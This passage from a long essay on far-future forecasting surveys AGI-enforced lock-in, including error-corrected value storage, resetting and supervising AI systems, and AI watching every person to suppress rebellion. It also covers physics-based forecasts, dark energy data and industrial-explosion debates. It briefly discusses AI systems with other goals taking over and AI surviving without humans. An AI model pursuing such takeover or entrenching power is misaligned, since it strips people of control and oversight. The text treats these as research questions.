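Fifty years without a failure would be unsurprising in every row, so we can't tell from them which row is right, even though the rows give very different forecasts for the next thousand years. The record also contains reversals. In 2025, 38 years after the referendum, Italy's government approved a bill to bring back nuclear power.

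A million-year ban would probably need an enforcer that lasted as long, and so would many of the projects that forecasters expect from our descendants.

### Making a want last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue in *AGI and Lock-in* that people could build such an enforcer. *Lock-in* means fixing some feature of a civilisation, such as its governing values, for an extremely long time. They assume the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can do all the relevant tasks at least as well and as cheaply as any human. They claim that an institution that ran on AGI and was backed by most of the world's economic and military power could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions. Their claim is about feasibility, and they discuss only briefly whether anyone would do it.

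Past regimes fell for reasons that AGI might remove. Some lost wars, as Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" did after twelve years. Others fell when armies turned against their rulers or when inventions such as the printing press spread new ideas. Rulers also died, though researchers disagree about how much that mattered. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. But an analysis by Sandberg indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if dictators didn't age.

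Writing preserves too little detail for an institution to settle new questions by its founders' values. For example, we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about gene editing. Finnveden and colleagues suggest storing whole minds instead, which might be human brains copied into software or AI systems that had spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant. The institution could then ask these minds about new dilemmas.

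The stored data would slowly decay, because bits in a computer's memory occasionally flip by accident. A calculation that Finnveden and colleagues link to assumes a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ flips per bit per day, which is typical of ordinary memory chips. The computer stores each bit several times and, once a day, resets every copy to the majority value. If the chance of a flip is f, three copies give the wrong majority only when two flip on the same day, which has a probability of about 3f². With five copies, three must flip, and the probability is about 10f³. A petabyte, or 8 × 10¹⁵ bits, would then fare as follows:

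| Copies of each bit | Daily chance of a wrong majority | The petabyte after a billion years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | almost every bit has flipped at least once |
| 3 | 7 × 10⁻²² | about two million wrong bits |
| 5 | 3 × 10⁻³² | 99.99% chance of no errors at all |

Fires and earthquakes can destroy a whole data centre, so the institution would also keep the petabyte in several places. If each of five sites has a 0.1% chance of disaster on any day, and the institution replaces a lost site within a day, the chance that all five fail together is 10⁻¹⁵ a day. The data would then have a 99.96% chance of surviving a billion years. Five copies at each of five sites come to 25 petabytes, which would fit on about a thousand hard drives. A civilisation in fierce competition might not want to store everything 25 times, but it could easily do this for a few crucial minds.

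These figures hold only if failures are independent. If a single cause, such as a war or a design flaw, wiped out all five sites even once every ten million years on average, the data would almost certainly be gone within a billion years. Adding more copies of each bit wouldn't help. Somebody would also have to supply electricity and replace worn-out hardware the whole time.

An institution can preserve a perfect record of its values and still abandon them. AI systems that keep learning may change their goals, particularly if their values, like ours, are a messy mix of habits and intuitions. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that when an important question comes up, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system and tell it only what it needs to know. It could also brief several copies differently and have them debate. It could reset its working systems often, and have others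 supervise those that must run for a long time.

If drift is random, a majority vote among many systems removes it, as it does for bit errors. But a vote doesn't protect against an argument that persuades all of them. The institution could keep its systems away from such arguments, and in the extreme case ban philosophy or halt technological progress. That might preserve the goal but prevent the institution from ever achieving it. An institution that stopped research before it could leave the Earth would be destroyed with the planet, and if it ruled everyone, Bostrom's box of possible technologies would never be filled.

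All of this requires AI systems that share the institution's goals, and nobody yet knows how to build those reliably. Finnveden and colleagues think solving a fairly easy version of the problem would be enough, since the systems don't need to be smarter than people, and a dominant institution could take its time and forbid rival AI. If nobody solves even this version, they expect AI systems with other goals to take over, which wouldn't bring back ordinary human politics either.

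If necessary, the institution could stop rebellions by assigning an AI to watch every person. In 2022, hardware that may match a human brain in raw computing power cost about ten dollars an hour to rent. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about 700 trillion dollars a year, some seven times the output of the world economy. Even at the slowest historical rate that Finnveden and colleagues cite, a sixfold fall in price per decade, the cost would drop to about 20 trillion dollars a year after twenty years. They think far less surveillance would probably be enough, because the institution would mainly have to stop people from building extremely destructive weapons or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

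They worry little about natural disasters, because an AI civilisation could survive years without sunlight. They take more seriously the chance of meeting aliens who are already powerful, though this probably wouldn't happen for billions of years. Usable energy will eventually run out, and there may be other surprises in physics. Their main uncertainty about rebels is whether a computer attack could do worldwide damage when power is so centralised. They also mention that a physics experiment might accidentally set off vacuum decay, the catastrophe Brown's engineers would have to avoid.

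They are most confident about an institution that lasts millions of years on Earth, since it could stagnate. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. But they admit they can't rule out every source of drift, and over a trillion years even a tiny risk matters. To have even a 37% chance of lasting that long at a constant risk, an institution could fail no more than once in a trillion years on average, and nobody can test anything for that long.

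An institution might avoid this problem by becoming steadily safer. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it could start with enough stability to last a few decades and use that time to arrange for a few centuries more. By the same calculation as for X, an institution whose risk of failing starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century has an 82% chance of lasting until something outside the calculation, such as the end of usable energy, stops it.

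They also argue for expecting lock-in, using the same form of reasoning as the argument from what physics permits. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state, it will eventually enter one. That conclusion would not follow if the chance shrank over time, but they reply that if stable states became permanently very unlikely, something must already be keeping society as it is. The reply is persuasive about stability in general, but it doesn't show which values would become permanent.

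### What lock-in does to a forecast

Formation Research, which works on preventing harmful lock-in, accepts that error correction could preserve values almost perfectly and regards this as a danger. It proposes adding random noise to the AI system in control, restarting it regularly or designing it to wear out. Noise would probably make the system worse at everything, including useful work, and a system able to redesign itself could remove a built-in restart. If such measures worked, they would bring back the drift that made past regimes temporary, making forecasts that assume permanent wants less reliable.

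MacAskill reaches a related conclusion in his 2025 work on *persistent path dependence*, the idea that the course of history can permanently affect where it ends up. He thinks several developments that could come this century might make early choices last, including institutions enforced by AI, much longer lives and the power to design the minds of those who come after us. Settling space might do the same if a star system is easy to defend once somebody holds it. He therefore disagrees with people who think the effects of nearly everything we do now, apart from causing or preventing extinction, will fade over millions of years.

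If he is right, lock-in could supply the lasting agent that the physics-permits-it argument needs. But an institution that locks in one goal can shut out others that physics allows and many people want. Suppose ten groups with incompatible aims are equally likely to gain permanent control. Each aim is possible and has a capable supporter and plenty of time, yet each has only a 10% chance of being achieved. The forecaster therefore has to predict who will win control. That struggle may be over within a century, and it is the kind of short-term political question the argument was supposed to avoid.

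### From "if" to "then"

In *If and Then*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2007) objects to the way people talk about distant technologies. He describes sentences that begin with a technology that might be possible and end with a consequence that demands attention now. For example, if people could live forever, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment was like murder. That conditional is reasonable, but he thinks it easily turns into the claim that anyone who doubts immortality research is complicit in murder. This claim drops the "if" and assumes that the research can succeed, which nobody has shown.

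He says one cause is a confusion between physical possibility, which covers whatever the laws of physics allow, and technical possibility, which covers only what people can build. This is an objection to the forbidden-or-engineering test. *Against nanoethics*, a blog post about his views, quotes his complaint that as a citizen he is "overtaxed" if he must prepare for everything those laws allow.

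Nordmann also thinks believers in such futures reverse the burden of proof. People who warned about global warming had to show that the trend was real before anyone would act. Bostrom, by contrast, wrote in 2006 that picturing 2050 without human-level AI meant making a big assumption that might well be false, so we should consider the alternative. Nordmann reads this as an inference from "we can't be sure it is impossible" to "it is as likely as not".

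The inference would be a bad one, but Bostrom asked only that people consider the possibility, and that advice looks sound now that many AI researchers expect human-level AI before 2050. Nordmann also mocked the draft minutes of a workshop on devices that let paralysed people spell out words with signals from their brains. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 a few years later, and the minutes suggested that it might match natural speech by 2020. It didn't, but in 2023 two teams reported implants that turned attempted speech into text at 62 and 78 words a minute, up to about half the speed of conversation. Nordmann doubted that any trend was leading towards devices that read thoughts, and these implants still don't, because they decode attempts to speak.

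He worries that ethicists, whose attention is limited, may debate immortality and neglect technologies that already affect people, such as brain electrodes that relieve tremors or depression and can change a patient's mood at the flick of a switch. He would replace the question "What will the future bring?" with "Why should we now accept this promise?"

The philosopher Rebecca Roache replied in 2008 that worrying about speculation is a distraction. If ethicists avoided every scenario that seemed too speculative, scientists would develop new technologies without ethical guidance, and some of the most important ethical projects would have to stop. She thinks people should focus on whatever most promotes what is valuable, whether or not it concerns the present. An unlikely disaster can deserve more preparation than a likely nuisance if it is bad enough.

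Arithmetic supports her. A 1% chance of losing a million lives means an expected loss of 10,000, while an even chance of losing a thousand means only 500. But this comparison depends on the 1% figure. If the chance of the larger disaster is one in a billion, the expected loss is a thousandth of a life, and Nordmann's electrodes should come first. The laws of physics may allow the disaster in either case, so we can't use them to choose between the two figures.

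## Two forecasts overturned by physics

Many forecasts of the far future are too vague to test, but two are easier to judge because their assumptions and calculations were published. Dyson (1979), in *Time without end*, argued that life could go on thinking forever. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, argued that advanced civilisations have good reason to sleep for more than a trillion years. Both arguments rely on information processing taking less energy at lower temperatures. Both turned out to have a problem that we can trace to a specific assumption.

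### Thinking forever on a finite supply of energy

In the 1970s, cosmologists expected that either gravity would stop the universe's expansion and pull everything back into a hot collapse, or the galaxies would drift apart forever, more and more slowly, while everything cooled. Most thought life was doomed in both cases. Freeman Dyson, a physicist at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, agreed about the collapse but thought life could survive the cold.

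He assumed that the laws of physics never change and that we already know the relevant ones. His evidence for the first assumption came from a body of uranium ore at Oklo in Gabon, which acted as a natural nuclear reactor about two billion years ago. The isotopes it left behind show that the strengths of nuclear and electric forces can't have drifted by more than a few parts in 10¹⁸ a year. He said that evidence for the second assumption was impossible in principle. He also assumed that consciousness depends on the structure of a brain and not on its material, so that our descendants could move into whatever body suited the cold.

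The calculation depends on Dyson's biological scaling hypothesis. He supposed that a copy of a creature running at half the temperature would have the same thoughts at half the speed, and that each thought would take half as much energy. A creature at temperature T would therefore think at a rate proportional to T and use power in proportion to T².

Getting rid of heat is harder. Dyson calculated that the most heat a very cold body can radiate is proportional to the cube of its temperature. Halving the temperature cuts the heat the creature produces to a quarter but the heat it can shed to an eighth, so below some temperature it would overheat. His solution was hibernation, in which the creature thinks for a while and then sleeps while its radiators keep working. Each time its temperature halves, the fraction of time it spends awake also halves.

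In Dyson's example, the temperature falls as t^(−3/8), where t is the age of the universe. Total thinking grows without limit, as t^(1/4), while the remaining energy falls as t^(−1/8) and never reaches zero. By the time the universe was 256 times its present age, the society would have used half its energy. The next quarter of the original store would support four times as much thinking as the first half did, and the next eighth would support sixteen times as much as the first half.

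Dyson estimated that a society as complex as the whole human species would need about 6 × 10³⁰ joules to survive forever, which is as much as the Sun radiates in a few hours. He admitted he didn't know what its members would use for muscles, eyes or brains.

### The expansion speeds up

In the 1990s, two teams of astronomers used exploding stars to measure how quickly gravity was slowing the expansion of the universe. In 1998 they announced that the expansion was speeding up, and had been for the last five or six billion years (Overbye 2002, *The Universe Might Last Forever, Astronomers Say, but Life Might Not*). Dyson had written that observation would soon settle whether the universe was closed or open. He noted that more complicated models existed but treated one simple model of each kind as representative, and the universe matched neither of those two.

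If a cosmological constant causes the acceleration, every observer is surrounded by a horizon that gives off a very faint glow, as a black hole's horizon does. The glow's temperature is about 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin and never falls. A creature could get colder only by running a refrigerator, which would use more energy than it saved.

This ruins Dyson's scheme. Once the creature has cooled to the temperature of the horizon, each thought takes at least as much energy as the one before, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. At that temperature, 6 × 10³⁰ joules could still power about 10⁵⁰ seconds' worth of thinking by a society as complex as ours, if it worked with perfect efficiency. The universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

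Dyson had also calculated that the sky would always be full of galaxies, since new ones would come into view as the old ones shrank, and that distant societies could exchange messages forever. Accelerating expansion reverses this. Krauss and Starkman estimate in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000) that in a little over two trillion years, the expansion will have stretched light from outside our local supercluster to wavelengths longer than the width of the horizon. Astronomers then could not see that other galaxies exist.

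Dyson accepted the gloomy conclusion for a universe that accelerates forever. But he told Overbye that the observations could be wrong, and that our descendants might rearrange the galaxies to save more of them from disappearing.

### Digital and analog life

Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman, physicists at Case Western Reserve University, also argued that the scheme would fail in a universe whose expansion doesn't accelerate. One of their objections is that a hibernating society needs an alarm clock, and a clock that uses energy has to get rid of heat just as the sleepers do. Any clock made from a finite number of particles will also break eventually, and nobody will be awake to repair it.

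Another objection comes from quantum mechanics. A finite object has distinct energy levels, with a gap between the lowest level and the next. A mind with a finite memory has to erase old thoughts to make room for new ones. Erasing gives off heat, which takes the mind to a lower energy level, and after enough thoughts it reaches the lowest one. Krauss and Starkman accept that a mind could avoid this by reshuffling the same data forever, but they don't count that as life.

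Dyson (2001), in *Is Life Analog or Digital?*, replied that they were right about digital life, which stores information in discrete states inside devices of a fixed size. He thought analog life might escape their conclusion, and gave the example of the Black Cloud from a novel by the astronomer Fred Hoyle, a living cloud of dust grains that communicate by electric and magnetic forces. The cloud expands as it cools, and the number of quantum states available to each grain grows as the 3/2 power of the cloud's size. If the cloud became 100 times as wide, each grain would have 1,000 times as many states. The cloud would always have lower energy states to move into, so it need never reach the lowest one.

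He also cited a theorem by the mathematicians Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards, who described a simple analog device that can measure numbers no digital computer can calculate. He admitted that the theorem doesn't prove anything about surviving in the cold. Krauss told Overbye that nobody knows whether a creature like the cloud can exist.

The example of the cloud answers the argument about energy levels, but the cloud must still wake after each sleep. A society that sleeps infinitely many times can survive only if the risk of never waking falls fast enough for the risks of all its sleeps to add up to a finite total. Krauss and Starkman think a finite amount of matter can't achieve this, because there is a limit to how reliable anyone can make it. They still expect that life could last more than 10⁵⁰ years if matter does.

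### Sleeping until the universe cools

Sandberg and colleagues wanted to explain why we see no aliens, even though a civilisation that arose early could have spread across much of the visible universe. They suggested that the aliens are aestivating, which is what animals do when they sleep through a hot summer. The hypothesis has six stated assumptions:

1. Some civilisations matured much earlier than ours.
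2. They can expand over large volumes of space and control what is there.
3. They have solved their coordination problems.
4. They can keep control of their territory against other civilisations.
5. At least some mature civilisations aestivate.
6. Aestivation is mostly invisible from outside.

The reason to sleep is the Landauer limit, which makes the minimum energy needed to erase a bit proportional to the temperature of the surroundings. Even reversible computers have to erase their errors, and Brown told Patel that he thinks some errors are inevitable because the universe will always "leak in".

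The radiation left over from the Big Bang now has a temperature of about 2.7 kelvin, so one joule is enough to erase about 4 × 10²² bits if the waste heat goes into that radiation. The expansion of the universe is cooling the radiation exponentially, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will be as cold as the radiation from the cosmological horizon, at 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. One joule will then be enough to erase about 4 × 10⁵² bits, 10³⁰ times as many. At that point, converting the Earth's mass into energy would support more computation than converting the mass of the whole observable universe now.

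The temperature floor that made Dyson's scheme fail also gives the sleepers a time to wake. If the universe went on cooling forever, waiting a little longer would always be better, and the sleepers would never wake. They wouldn't notice the wait, so even a fairly impatient civilisation might accept it.

Sandberg and colleagues accept that a real machine would gain much less. Below about 10⁻⁸ kelvin, most errors come from quantum tunnelling, in which a stored bit flips without any heat, so further cooling hardly reduces them. The universe will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, and the gain by then will be a factor of about 270 million.

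Their hypothesis also makes predictions that astronomers can check. Sleepers would want to preserve their resources, so they might prevent the formation of stars heavy enough to become black holes. But they would have little reason to put out ordinary stars, since a typical star loses less than 0.1% of its mass by shining. A single civilisation that stayed awake and visible would contradict the explanation, so the hypothesis may require the sleepers to enforce quiet throughout their territory.

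### Where the entropy goes

Charles Bennett, who had shown that computers can work reversibly, worked with Hanson and the physicist Jess Riedel to find the flaw. In *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (2019), they accept the Landauer limit but object that the aestivation argument tacitly requires a civilisation to dump its unwanted entropy into the background radiation. A civilisation can instead put entropy into anything that isn't already at its maximum entropy, and the present universe is full of such things.

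A civilisation uses up *negentropy* when it erases bits. Negentropy is the difference between the maximum entropy a system could have and the entropy it has. One bit of negentropy is enough to erase one bit of error at any temperature.

Suppose a civilisation has two perfectly insulated blocks, one at 400 kelvin and the other at 100. Each takes C = 1,000 joules to warm by one degree. The civilisation lets heat flow from the hot block to the cold one through an ideal engine. The engine drives a machine that erases bits and pushes their entropy into the cold block as heat. All the energy stays in the two blocks, so both end up at 250 kelvin. Their combined entropy has risen by

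ΔS = C ln(250/400) + C ln(250/100) ≈ 446 joules per kelvin.

Dividing by k ln 2 gives about 4.7 × 10²⁵ erased bits. The temperature of the sky doesn't appear in the calculation, so the civilisation gets the same number whether it does this today or in a trillion years.

The two blocks are now at the same temperature, but they are still warmer than the sky. An ideal engine running between the blocks and the sky's background radiation could erase another 2 × 10²⁸ bits today. If the civilisation waited until the sky was as cold as it will ever be, the engine could erase 2 × 10⁵⁸. Waiting therefore helps at this stage, by almost the full factor of 10³⁰. Using the temperature difference between the blocks first hasn't spoiled that opportunity, because each bit erased earlier reduces the later total by exactly one bit.

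Bennett and colleagues conclude that a civilisation benefits from waiting only if it meets two conditions. It must control all the matter it can reach, well enough to prevent heat from leaking away or mixing wastefully. It must also have used up every difference within that matter, so that all of it is in equilibrium. Until then, the civilisation can stay active without reducing what it can do later.

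Even a civilisation whose own matter is all at one temperature needn't sleep if there is unclaimed matter nearby. It could build an insulated box, trap some of the background radiation inside, and use that as a new cold reservoir. It would keep control of any entropy it put into the trapped radiation and could undo the transfer later, which it couldn't do if it released the entropy into the open sky. The cooling of the universe is therefore a reason to take control of more matter, and if early civilisations exist, we still need to explain why we don't see them doing so.

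Bennett and colleagues also doubt that waiting would still bring a gain in a realistic model of the universe. Photons become so sparse that heat takes extremely long to escape, no insulation is perfect, and a machine can't be smaller than its atoms. Some of these problems would affect their own calculation as well as the original one.

The mistake was in the step from the Landauer limit to the value of waiting, not in any of the six listed assumptions. Sandberg and colleagues came close to noticing it when they mentioned that an ordered reservoir of something other than energy could be used to erase information. But they presumed that making such a reservoir would take work unless an untapped one could be found, and they counted resources in kilograms and joules. Sandberg later confirmed that his critics had summarised the argument fairly.

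### If dark energy changes

Both stories depend on the cosmological constant not changing, and scientists' views on the fate of the universe have changed often. Brown pointed out to Patel that a century ago scientists thought the universe was static. Then they learned that it was expanding, argued for decades about whether it would collapse, and found in the 1990s that its expansion was accelerating.

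The next change may come from DESI, the survey that has found hints of changing dark energy. It measures a slight excess of galaxy pairs about 500 million light years apart, a pattern that sound waves left in the early universe. Astronomers can compare the apparent size of this pattern at different distances to work out how fast space expanded at different times.

The second data release, in March 2025, covered more than 14 million galaxies and quasars. Adding one catalogue of supernovae gave a preference of 4.2 standard deviations for changing dark energy, while adding either of two others instead gave 2.8 or 3.8. The team behind the first catalogue recalibrated it in November 2025, and the 4.2 fell to 3.2. In papers from 2026, cosmologists still disagree about how to interpret the results, which fall short of a discovery.

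If dark energy were constant, chance alone would produce a discrepancy of 3.2 standard deviations about once in 700 tries. But an error in calibrating the supernovae could also produce the discrepancy, as the recalibration showed, so the odds that dark energy changes are not 700 to one.

Suppose dark energy really does change. Astronomers usually describe the change in w, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density, with the formula

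w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a),

where a is the scale of space, equal to 1 today. The combination of data that gave 4.2 has w₀ at about −0.75 and wₐ at about −0.86. If the formula held in the future, w would rise above −1/3 when space had stretched by another 50%, and the horizon that limits our descendants' reach would disappear if w stayed there. But the formula is only a convenient way to describe the past. Taken literally, it has w rising without limit, which isn't a serious prediction. DESI could prove that dark energy has changed and still leave its distant future unknown.

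If dark energy fades towards zero, the horizon's temperature falls with it, and the minimum temperature that stopped Dyson's creatures disappears. The physicists Katherine Freese and William Kinney studied such cases in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*. According to the University of Texas' *The future of life in the universe*, life can't persist if dark energy is constant but should be able to go on if it keeps decreasing. The objections about alarm clocks and energy levels would still apply.

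Dark energy could also become negative and pull the universe back together. Stanford University's *'Runaway universe' may collapse in 10 billion years* (2002) described research suggesting that this might happen. The aestivation hypothesis requires a wait more than a hundred times as long, so if the universe collapsed that soon, a civilisation that had gone to sleep to save energy would never get to use it.

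### Predicting what people will learn

The philosopher Karl Popper thought forecasts like these fail for a general reason. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that nobody can scientifically predict the growth of knowledge, because we can't know today what we will only discover tomorrow. Someone who could state the contents of a physics textbook from 2200 would already have made the discoveries in it. Since human history depends heavily on what people know, he concluded that nobody can predict its course, though he allowed that some narrower social predictions are possible.

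Nicholas Rescher, an American philosopher who wrote several books on prediction and the limits of science, argued that we can't even foresee the questions future scientists will ask. A question makes sense only to people who hold certain beliefs, and those beliefs come from new discoveries. In 1800, for example, nobody could have asked whether dark energy changes over time.

But a forecaster can state a limit without predicting any discoveries. She can say that nobody will ever get more than mc² of energy from a mass m without knowing what engines people will invent. "We can put limits on things based on ordinary physics," Krauss told Overbye. Later theories also have to agree with earlier ones wherever experiments have tested them. Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity, but Newton's equations are still accurate enough to plan most space missions.

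This is a good defence of limits, and both cases fit it. The argument about aestivation didn't disprove the Landauer limit. The 1998 discovery didn't disprove general relativity either, since Einstein had put a cosmological constant into its equations in 1917. But neither forecast was only about limits. Dyson also had to know what the universe contained, which he couldn't learn from the laws of physics alone.

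The aestivation hypothesis was more ambitious still, because it concerned what clever agents would choose to do. A forecaster who predicts this assumes she has found their best option. Three critics found a better one within a few years, and civilisations a billion years older than ours would presumably find options that nobody on Earth has considered. An upper bound on capability is much less vulnerable to this problem, because it applies to every option, including those nobody has thought of.

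Some limits are also more secure than others. Brown told Patel that he was highly confident about the mc² limit, at least until the expansion of the universe matters, since energy isn't conserved across an expanding universe. He called some of the other bounds they had discussed "somewhat fragile". His 98% chance that the speed of light remains a limit covers only the next century, and he thought that a million years might be long enough for the question to be absorbed into a greater one.

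We can infer surprisingly little about the million years from that figure. If the limit had an independent 2% chance of being overturned every century, its chance of lasting a million years would be about one in 10⁸⁸. But a law of nature doesn't become false with age. Perhaps there is a 5% chance that the limit is false and, if it is, a 40% chance that someone will discover this within a century. The limit would then also have a 98% chance of lasting the next century, but its chance of lasting a million years would be at least 95%.

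## The distance between a possible design and a working one

A forecaster who shows that a design obeys the laws of physics hasn't shown that anyone can build it starting from today's tools. The builders need a sequence of intermediate machines that they can make, with materials and suppliers for each one. They also need error rates low enough for millions of parts to work together, and skills that may not be in any textbook. Some experiments will take years however clever the builders are, and someone must have a reason to fund every stage.

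Denain and Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complain that people who forecast the effects of advanced AI mostly skip all this. Their essay appeared in July in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. It responds to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, who wrote that a vast population of superhuman AI agents will probably develop technologies "like near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology" within a year or two of starting to invent things.

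Denain and Ho find it quite plausible that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. But Cotra's forecast also assumes that a shortage of skilled workers is the main obstacle to these technologies, and Denain and Ho don't think anyone has worked out whether it is. They suggest that researchers define one technology concretely, state what the AI can do and how many copies of it there are, and then estimate how long developing the technology would take. They don't make such an estimate themselves.

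Denain and Ho address the objection that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. They reply that a forecaster can start with AIs that are easier to picture. If a billion AIs as good as top human experts could build molecular nanotechnology within a few years, a billion smarter ones surely could too. This reasoning can't rule a technology out, because smarter AIs might succeed where the expert-level ones would fail.

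Denain and Ho offer two successes in reply to people who think the future is too uncertain to forecast. Tsiolkovsky argued in 1903 that rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before one reached space. Arthur C. Clarke proposed relaying radio and television through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator, about 19 years before the first such satellite was launched. They admit that they picked examples that suit their case. Rocketry also had a rich customer long before anybody could reach orbit, because armies wanted rockets that flew a few hundred kilometres.

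### How far away is a Dyson sphere?

A Dyson sphere is a shell or swarm of solar collectors that catches most of a star's light. Armstrong and Sandberg designed such a swarm, with Mercury as its raw material, but their design includes no detailed assumptions about AI. Denain and Ho know of only one public study of the kind they want, by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving who trained as a physicist. His study concerns solar power on Earth.

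In *The AI industrial explosion part 4*, Binder assumes abundant robot labour and asks how fast a solar power system could reproduce itself. His panels last one year instead of the usual twenty-five, which saves much material. With storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the system would take about ten days to generate the energy used to build it. When he includes the factories and the time materials spend in processing, the system could double in about 16 days. Even with delays of up to twelve days at every link in the supply chain, all his designs double in between ten days and a month.

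We can use Binder's figures to estimate how far his system would take us toward a Dyson sphere. The world now uses about 18 terawatts, and the system would produce about 6,000 if it covered all the land on Earth, which is a little over eight doublings. Reaching the Sun's whole output, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts, would take another 36. So about four-fifths of the doublings would have to happen in space, where nobody has made a solar panel out of local rock. The laws of physics fix the number of doublings, but we can infer very little from them about how long each one takes. At one doubling a month, the 36 in space would take three years, and at one a decade they would take 360.

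They are even less informative about how long it takes to get started. Armstrong and Sandberg's schedule starts with solar panels and mining equipment already working on Mercury. NASA's MESSENGER is the only spacecraft known to have reached Mercury's surface, and it crashed there in 2015 after running out of fuel.

Particular materials can run short even on Earth. Binder's panels contain caesium and iodine, and known reserves of both would run out at around 100 terawatts. Tin would become a problem near 1,000 terawatts. He thinks people could extract iodine from seawater and design panels without caesium. That is probably true, but somebody would have to develop those panels and test how long they last outdoors.

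### What faster research could shorten

AI is already speeding up the parts of research that happen inside computers. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 455*, reports that it now automates a major part of AI research and development. He cites METR's estimates that in 2022 AI could do tasks that take a skilled person about 30 seconds, succeeding half the time, and that by 2026 it could do tasks of about 12 hours at the same success rate. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts especially strong gains on software tasks whose results are easy and inexpensive to check.

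Much of the work on a new machine takes a long time to check. Suppose a technology would take human researchers 30 years, 20 for thinking, designing and programming and 10 for building test machines and waiting for results. Researchers who thought a hundred times faster would finish in 10.2 years, and those who thought a million times faster would still need 10. They could shorten those 10 years by choosing better experiments and running many at once, but not if each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

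Even in old industries, a process can stay inefficient for a long time. Binder points out that manufacturers still make titanium by the same process, which uses far more energy than the thermodynamic minimum, because every attempt to replace it has failed. AI might find a better process, or it might only find out why the earlier attempts failed.

Unwritten skill is harder to quantify. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee debate when AI systems could survive and multiply if every human died. This matters for a Dyson sphere because machines on Mercury would have few or no humans nearby. Lee imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving only the machines and the textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings keep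 a particular machine from malfunctioning.

Cotra answers that companies have a strong financial motive to train AI on this kind of work, so AI may have the knowledge before anyone needs it to. She adds that a sufficiently general AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and learn by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within twenty, with a median of fifty years and a 10 or 20% chance that it never happens.

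Lee's doubts come partly from reporting on delivery robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university campus where simple four-mile-an-hour robots were delivering lunches. They worked well, and he wrote that they would soon be everywhere. They aren't, though he can't identify any major breakthrough they lacked. He suspects that they needed too much maintenance for a business with thin margins. A prototype that costs a million dollars and breaks down every few days proves that a robot is possible, but it won't sell in large numbers.

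Cotra argues in a separate essay that this matters less in the AI industry. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay the use of AI systems there by more than a couple of years once the systems have the necessary abilities. AI companies are eager to automate and could buy up suppliers that are slower to do so.

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, also expects fast growth after a slow start. He uses US government data on what each industry buys from the others to calculate that a fully automated economy with the methods of 2017 could double its output about once a year. But today's economy has few robots and not enough of the machine tools that make them, so total production would take several years to double for the first time, and electricity generation would take about four years. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* likewise expects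 physical industry to speed up later than AI research and less sharply. It expects AI to direct human workers first, then robots to build more robots, and nanotechnology to come last.

These are still calculations about what could happen. Vasco Grilo, who shared *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), Moorhouse's interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Binder is least sure about robots and silicon chips, because their long supply chains are harder to analyse from first principles than energy or mining. This is a serious gap because a Dyson sphere would need enormous numbers of both robots and chips.

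Cotra's figure of a year or two therefore looks much too short for anything that depends on a new industry in space, though less unreasonable for a single laboratory device. But an error of a century matters little to someone forecasting the next million years, who mainly needs to know whether the gap between a possible design and a working one eventually closes. Three technologies with well-understood physics give some evidence about that.

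### Molecular manufacturing

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Drexler described assemblers, tiny devices that would build almost anything with atomic precision by holding reactive molecules in the right places. Richard Smalley, a Nobel-winning chemist, replied in *Scientific American* in 2001 that they couldn't work. He argued that to control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom near the reaction site, and there wouldn't be room for that many manipulators. He also argued that the atoms would stick to the manipulators. He called these the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems.

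*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) contains four letters between the two men. Drexler said that his assemblers had no fingers for handling individual atoms and didn't need them. When two molecules react, most of their atoms stay bonded to their neighbours, so a machine has to position only the molecules. Enzymes also work without fingers, as do ribosomes, which build the cell's proteins.

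Smalley focused on the enzymes. He wrote that they work only in water, and that nothing that works in water can make steel, silicon or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. If Drexler meant to do such precise chemistry without water, Smalley wanted him to explain how. Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would use conveyors, computers and positioning devices, and holding the molecules in place would prevent most unwanted reactions by keeping the wrong molecules apart. He expected about a million reliable steps per second for well-chosen ingredients.

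Smalley thought molecular assemblers were a fantasy. He wrote that pushing two molecules together will cause a reaction, but usually not the one you want.

Smalley's claim that controlled chemistry needs water was weak. According to Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology*, Drexler wrote in 2004 that he had heard of scientists who agreed with Smalley's conclusion, but of none who would endorse this argument. Smalley's better point attracted less attention. He said he had never seen a convincing argument that more than a very short list of reactions would work reliably. Chemists have to find out how long that list is by trying the reactions, because no law of nature gives its length.

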